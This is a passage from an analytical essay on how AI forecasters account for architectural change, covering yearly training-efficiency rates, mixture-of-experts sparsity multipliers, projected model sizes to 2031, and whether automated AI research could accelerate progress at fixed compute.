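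## How forecasters allow for architectural change

Forecasters deal with future architectures in three ways. Most fold them into a yearly rate at which training becomes more efficient. Some model specific changes, such as sparser models. Others assume that current designs continue and mention breakthroughs only as a caveat. The choice greatly affects the forecast. From 2026 to 2031, one published range of yearly rates implies that training becomes at least 32 times and at most about 300 million times more efficient, whereas one detailed projection of model sizes for the same years includes only a twofold gain from architecture.

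### A single yearly rate

In February 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guessed that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. A year earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei had guessed about fourfold a year, up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold. The table shows how long a tenfold gain would take at each rate.

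| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68 | 4.4 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 | 1.7 years |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 | 1 year |
| Ho, 2026, 80% interval | 2 to 50 | 3.3 years to 7 months |

Many such estimates track how much compute successive models used to reach a chosen level of capability. With so few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold gain per year. Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, and Ho converts that improvement into a yearly gain of two to five times. The published estimates and their error ranges run from 1.1 to 300. Ho's tenfold figure is a judgement based on all of them, with an allowance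 for the later stages of training, for which there is little public data.

These rates are weak evidence about architecture because they also include gains from better data and training methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that algorithmic changes alone could explain a gain that large.

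Forecasters who use these rates also assume that an improvement cuts costs by the same factor at every budget. In Amodei's example, a twofold multiplier cuts the cost of a model that solves 40 percent of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of one that solves 60 percent from $100 million to $50 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* plots capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and in its main estimate progress can raise the line but not steepen it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines algorithms and data in one coefficient and argues that gains in the scaling exponent would not change its results. That may be true for its question of whether developers with small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier, but a forecast for a particular year is more sensitive to such gains.

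If gains grow with scale, a rate of improvement measured while budgets were rising will be too high once budgets stop rising. Under Tian and colleagues' law, a fine-grained expert model with an unchanged design would appear to improve by about 15 percent a year while budgets grow about fourfold a year.

### A projection of model sizes to 2031

The second approach can start from hardware. One forecaster's 2026 projection estimates the power available for each year's largest training run, from 300 megawatts for a 2026 model to 11 gigawatts for a 2031 model. It assumes three months of training at 40 percent utilization, splits the resulting compute between parameters and data, and checks that the finished model would fit on chips that can generate text quickly.

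| Model year | Training FLOPs | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

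Architecture contributes only once, in 2028, when larger groups of connected chips make a sparsity of 30 practical. The forecaster estimates that a sparsity of 8 cuts compute threefold compared with a dense model and a sparsity of 30 cuts it sixfold, so moving from 8 to 30 gives a twofold gain. Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, making the combined gain 30-fold, which the forecaster lowers to about 20-fold because text runs short. From 2028 to 2031 compute grows another 11-fold, but sparsity stays at 30. Sparser models need more text per active parameter, so the shortage makes extra sparsity less useful.

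The forecaster read the factors of 3 and 6 off charts by Abnar and colleagues, who don't state a multiplier. Their largest budget was 10^21 FLOPs, less than a millionth of the projected budget for 2026. They also define sparsity by experts, while the projection defines it by parameters. Because attention is always active, storing 30 times as many parameters as a token uses means leaving about 98 percent of the experts idle, the highest level they tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, which also defines sparsity by parameters, found the same fall in loss at all five budgets it examined. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

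For a similar increase in sparsity, the Kimi K2 developers measured a gain of about 1.5 times, and Ludziejewski and colleagues measured about 1.7. Tian and colleagues' law gives 1.7 at 10^20 FLOPs, 2.0 at 10^22 and, if it holds that far, 3.2 at 10^28. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable, but keeping it constant is an assumption, and Abnar and colleagues' results mildly favour a multiplier that grows.

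A bigger uncertainty is whether the most advanced models today have a sparsity of only 8, meaning that they store 8 times as many parameters as they use for each token. For Kimi K2 the ratio is 32, and for Kimi K3 it is 27. If the leading American models are equally sparse, the gain projected for 2028 has already happened. The forecaster argues that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they are short of compute. When memory limits the total number of parameters, using more of them per token makes a better model, if the developer has enough compute. The leading companies don't publish these figures, so outsiders can't confirm how sparse their models are.

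### A factor of eight from experts

Another forecaster argues that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce compute by a factor of about 8 at the current frontier. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a factor of 2, based on five earlier comparisons. One found slightly less than 2, another about 2, and a third much less. The fourth found more but didn't match compute, and the fifth had noisy results. The forecaster bases the higher estimate on newer papers, which set out to measure scaling and use many small experts, as current models do. The forecaster also notes that the human brain is very sparse, but this is only a loose analogy.

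The forecaster's estimate of an eightfold saving is a plausible compromise between several scaling laws, but does not follow from any one of them. The main paper cited is by Tian and colleagues, whose law gives a 7.2-fold saving at 10^22 FLOPs for a model using 3.1 percent of its experts. At 10^27 FLOPs, roughly the compute projected for a leading 2026 model, the same law gives a 23-fold saving, while Ludziejewski and colleagues' law for 32 experts gives about 5-fold. The forecaster also cites the 20-fold saving that Krajewski and colleagues projected for 10^20 FLOPs, but suspects that it is too high.

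The disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their accounting ends in 2023. Mixtral, a well-known mixture-of-experts model from that year, had large experts and used a quarter of them for each token. For a model that uses a quarter of its experts, with fairly large experts, Tian and colleagues' law gives a factor of 2.1 at 10^22 FLOPs. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for 2023 designs but too low for the much sparser ones that followed.

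### Leaving breakthroughs out

The model-size projection covers everything else with a caveat that new algorithms could appear suddenly and that the forecast holds only while current methods last. If changes as large as the transformer arrive at random about once in fourteen years, as the historical record roughly suggests, there is a 30 percent chance of at least one in any five-year period. That rate is uncertain, so the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 86 percent.

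Some forecasters put a probability on faster progress without saying what would cause it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an August 2025 survey in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8 percent. A new architecture is only one of several possible causes.

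### Whether automated research could escape the need for compute

Scale-dependent gains matter most in the debate about AI systems that do AI research. If better systems find better algorithms, and these produce still better systems, progress could accelerate without any more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition for this as a product of three quantities:

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

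The paper measures capability with an index of benchmark scores. It assumes that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. It also estimates that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index. On these figures, progress would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI after the index rose 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. According to the paper, even that figure is too high.

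With those inputs, the product is about 0.56. The table shows how it changes with the assumed yearly gain in efficiency, if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Product |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets) | 0.2 |
| 2.5 (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier budgets) | 0.5 |
| 3 (used in the paper) | 0.6 |
| 4 (Amodei) | 0.7 |
| 10 (Ho) | 1.2 |

The product passes 1 at a rate of about 7, so Ho's central estimate implies that progress could already sustain itself, while the others imply that it could not. But Ho's rate was measured while training budgets were growing. If the growing budgets caused part of that progress, the rate would be lower with fixed compute. In that case the third quantity would also be too high, because it is based on the assumption that a more efficient algorithm is as good as more compute.

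Compute can limit both the use of new ideas and the search for them. An architecture with a better scaling exponent reaches its full advantage only in large training runs, even if researchers discover it early. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that discovery needs large runs too. Josephson's team added three improvements that work at any scale to a 165-million-parameter model, and together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson contrasts this with the transformer's factor of 10 to 50 or more, and attributes perhaps 99 percent of past gains to advances that show little benefit at small scale.

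The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already tenfold in very small runs, so it is a poor example of an idea that only a large budget could reveal. Josephson's other main example, multi-query attention, saves memory but has a training multiplier of 1. Better evidence for needing large runs comes from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. Ho quotes him as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If he is right, researchers need large tests to reject bad ideas, even if they can notice good ones in small tests.

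One critic of the compute argument is Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled this kind of acceleration. He points out that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outsiders can afford. He thus concedes that full-size runs aren't always necessary, but still ties discovery to a large supply of compute.

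*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best with large compute budgets because their budgets were growing, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. With compute fixed, automated researchers would search for methods that work well at that scale, as university groups already do. Ho adds that many small gains could accumulate, or that better data and training tasks could drive progress instead. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them, but accepts that far more capable researchers might succeed.

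So far, AI agents do best at finding cheap improvements. In a METR test where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they quickly found some optimizations, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, and its returns declined much more slowly. Besides chips, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of automated workers and recombining their results could slow progress, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

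Ho concludes that compute will probably be a strong bottleneck but may not prevent rapid acceleration. Ho gives roughly a 15 percent chance to an extreme case in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

### A worked forecast

A forecast for a specific architecture needs a multiplier M0 at a tested budget C0, a slope s and a target budget C. The slope is the number of orders of magnitude by which the multiplier grows for each tenfold increase in compute. If it stays constant,

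M = M0 · 10^(sn), with n = log10(C/C0).

The two 2025 laws supply the ranges for how much compute experts save over a dense model. For models using about 3 percent of their experts, Ludziejewski and colleagues' law gives a multiplier of 2.9 at 10^20 FLOPs and a slope of 0.04. Tian and colleagues' law gives 4.6 and 0.10 with fine-grained experts. The target budgets run from 10^25 FLOPs, a few times the compute of Kimi K2, to 10^29, the projected budget for 2030. The middle values are a multiplier of 3.7 and a slope of 0.07, which give a forecast multiplier of 11 at 10^27 FLOPs. The table changes one input at a time.

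| Input | Low | Middle | High | Forecast multiplier | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 9 to 14 | 1.6 |
| Slope | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 7 to 19 | 2.6 |
| Target budget | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 | 8 to 16 | 1.9 |

The slope matters most. The forecast is 4.6 with all three inputs at their low values and about 37 with all three at their high values. If the gain doesn't grow, it stays at 3.7.

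This ranking depends on how far the forecast extends beyond the test. The starting multiplier matters more than the slope up to about 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 3.3 orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the slope matters more after that. The ranking also leaves out Krajewski and colleagues' 2024 law, which gives a multiplier of 22 at 10^20 FLOPs with the best granularity. Including it would raise the top of the first row to 68 and make the starting multiplier the largest source of uncertainty. That law is based on small runs with uniform settings, so it deserves less weight.

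Testing at a larger budget reduces the slope's effect on the forecast. If researchers measured the multiplier at 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, the size of Tian and colleagues' validation run, the same range of slopes would change the forecast for 10^27 FLOPs by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.6.

Mixture-of-experts models are already widely used, so a forecast of further gains has to start from newer designs. By the same formula, Chen and colleagues' growing transformer would have a multiplier of about 3 over a dense model at 10^27 FLOPs. At that scale, *SMELT*'s looped models would have a multiplier over a mixture-of-experts baseline of about 1.2 if the gain stopped growing after 10^21 FLOPs, and about 2.6 if it grew as the paper's fitted exponents imply.
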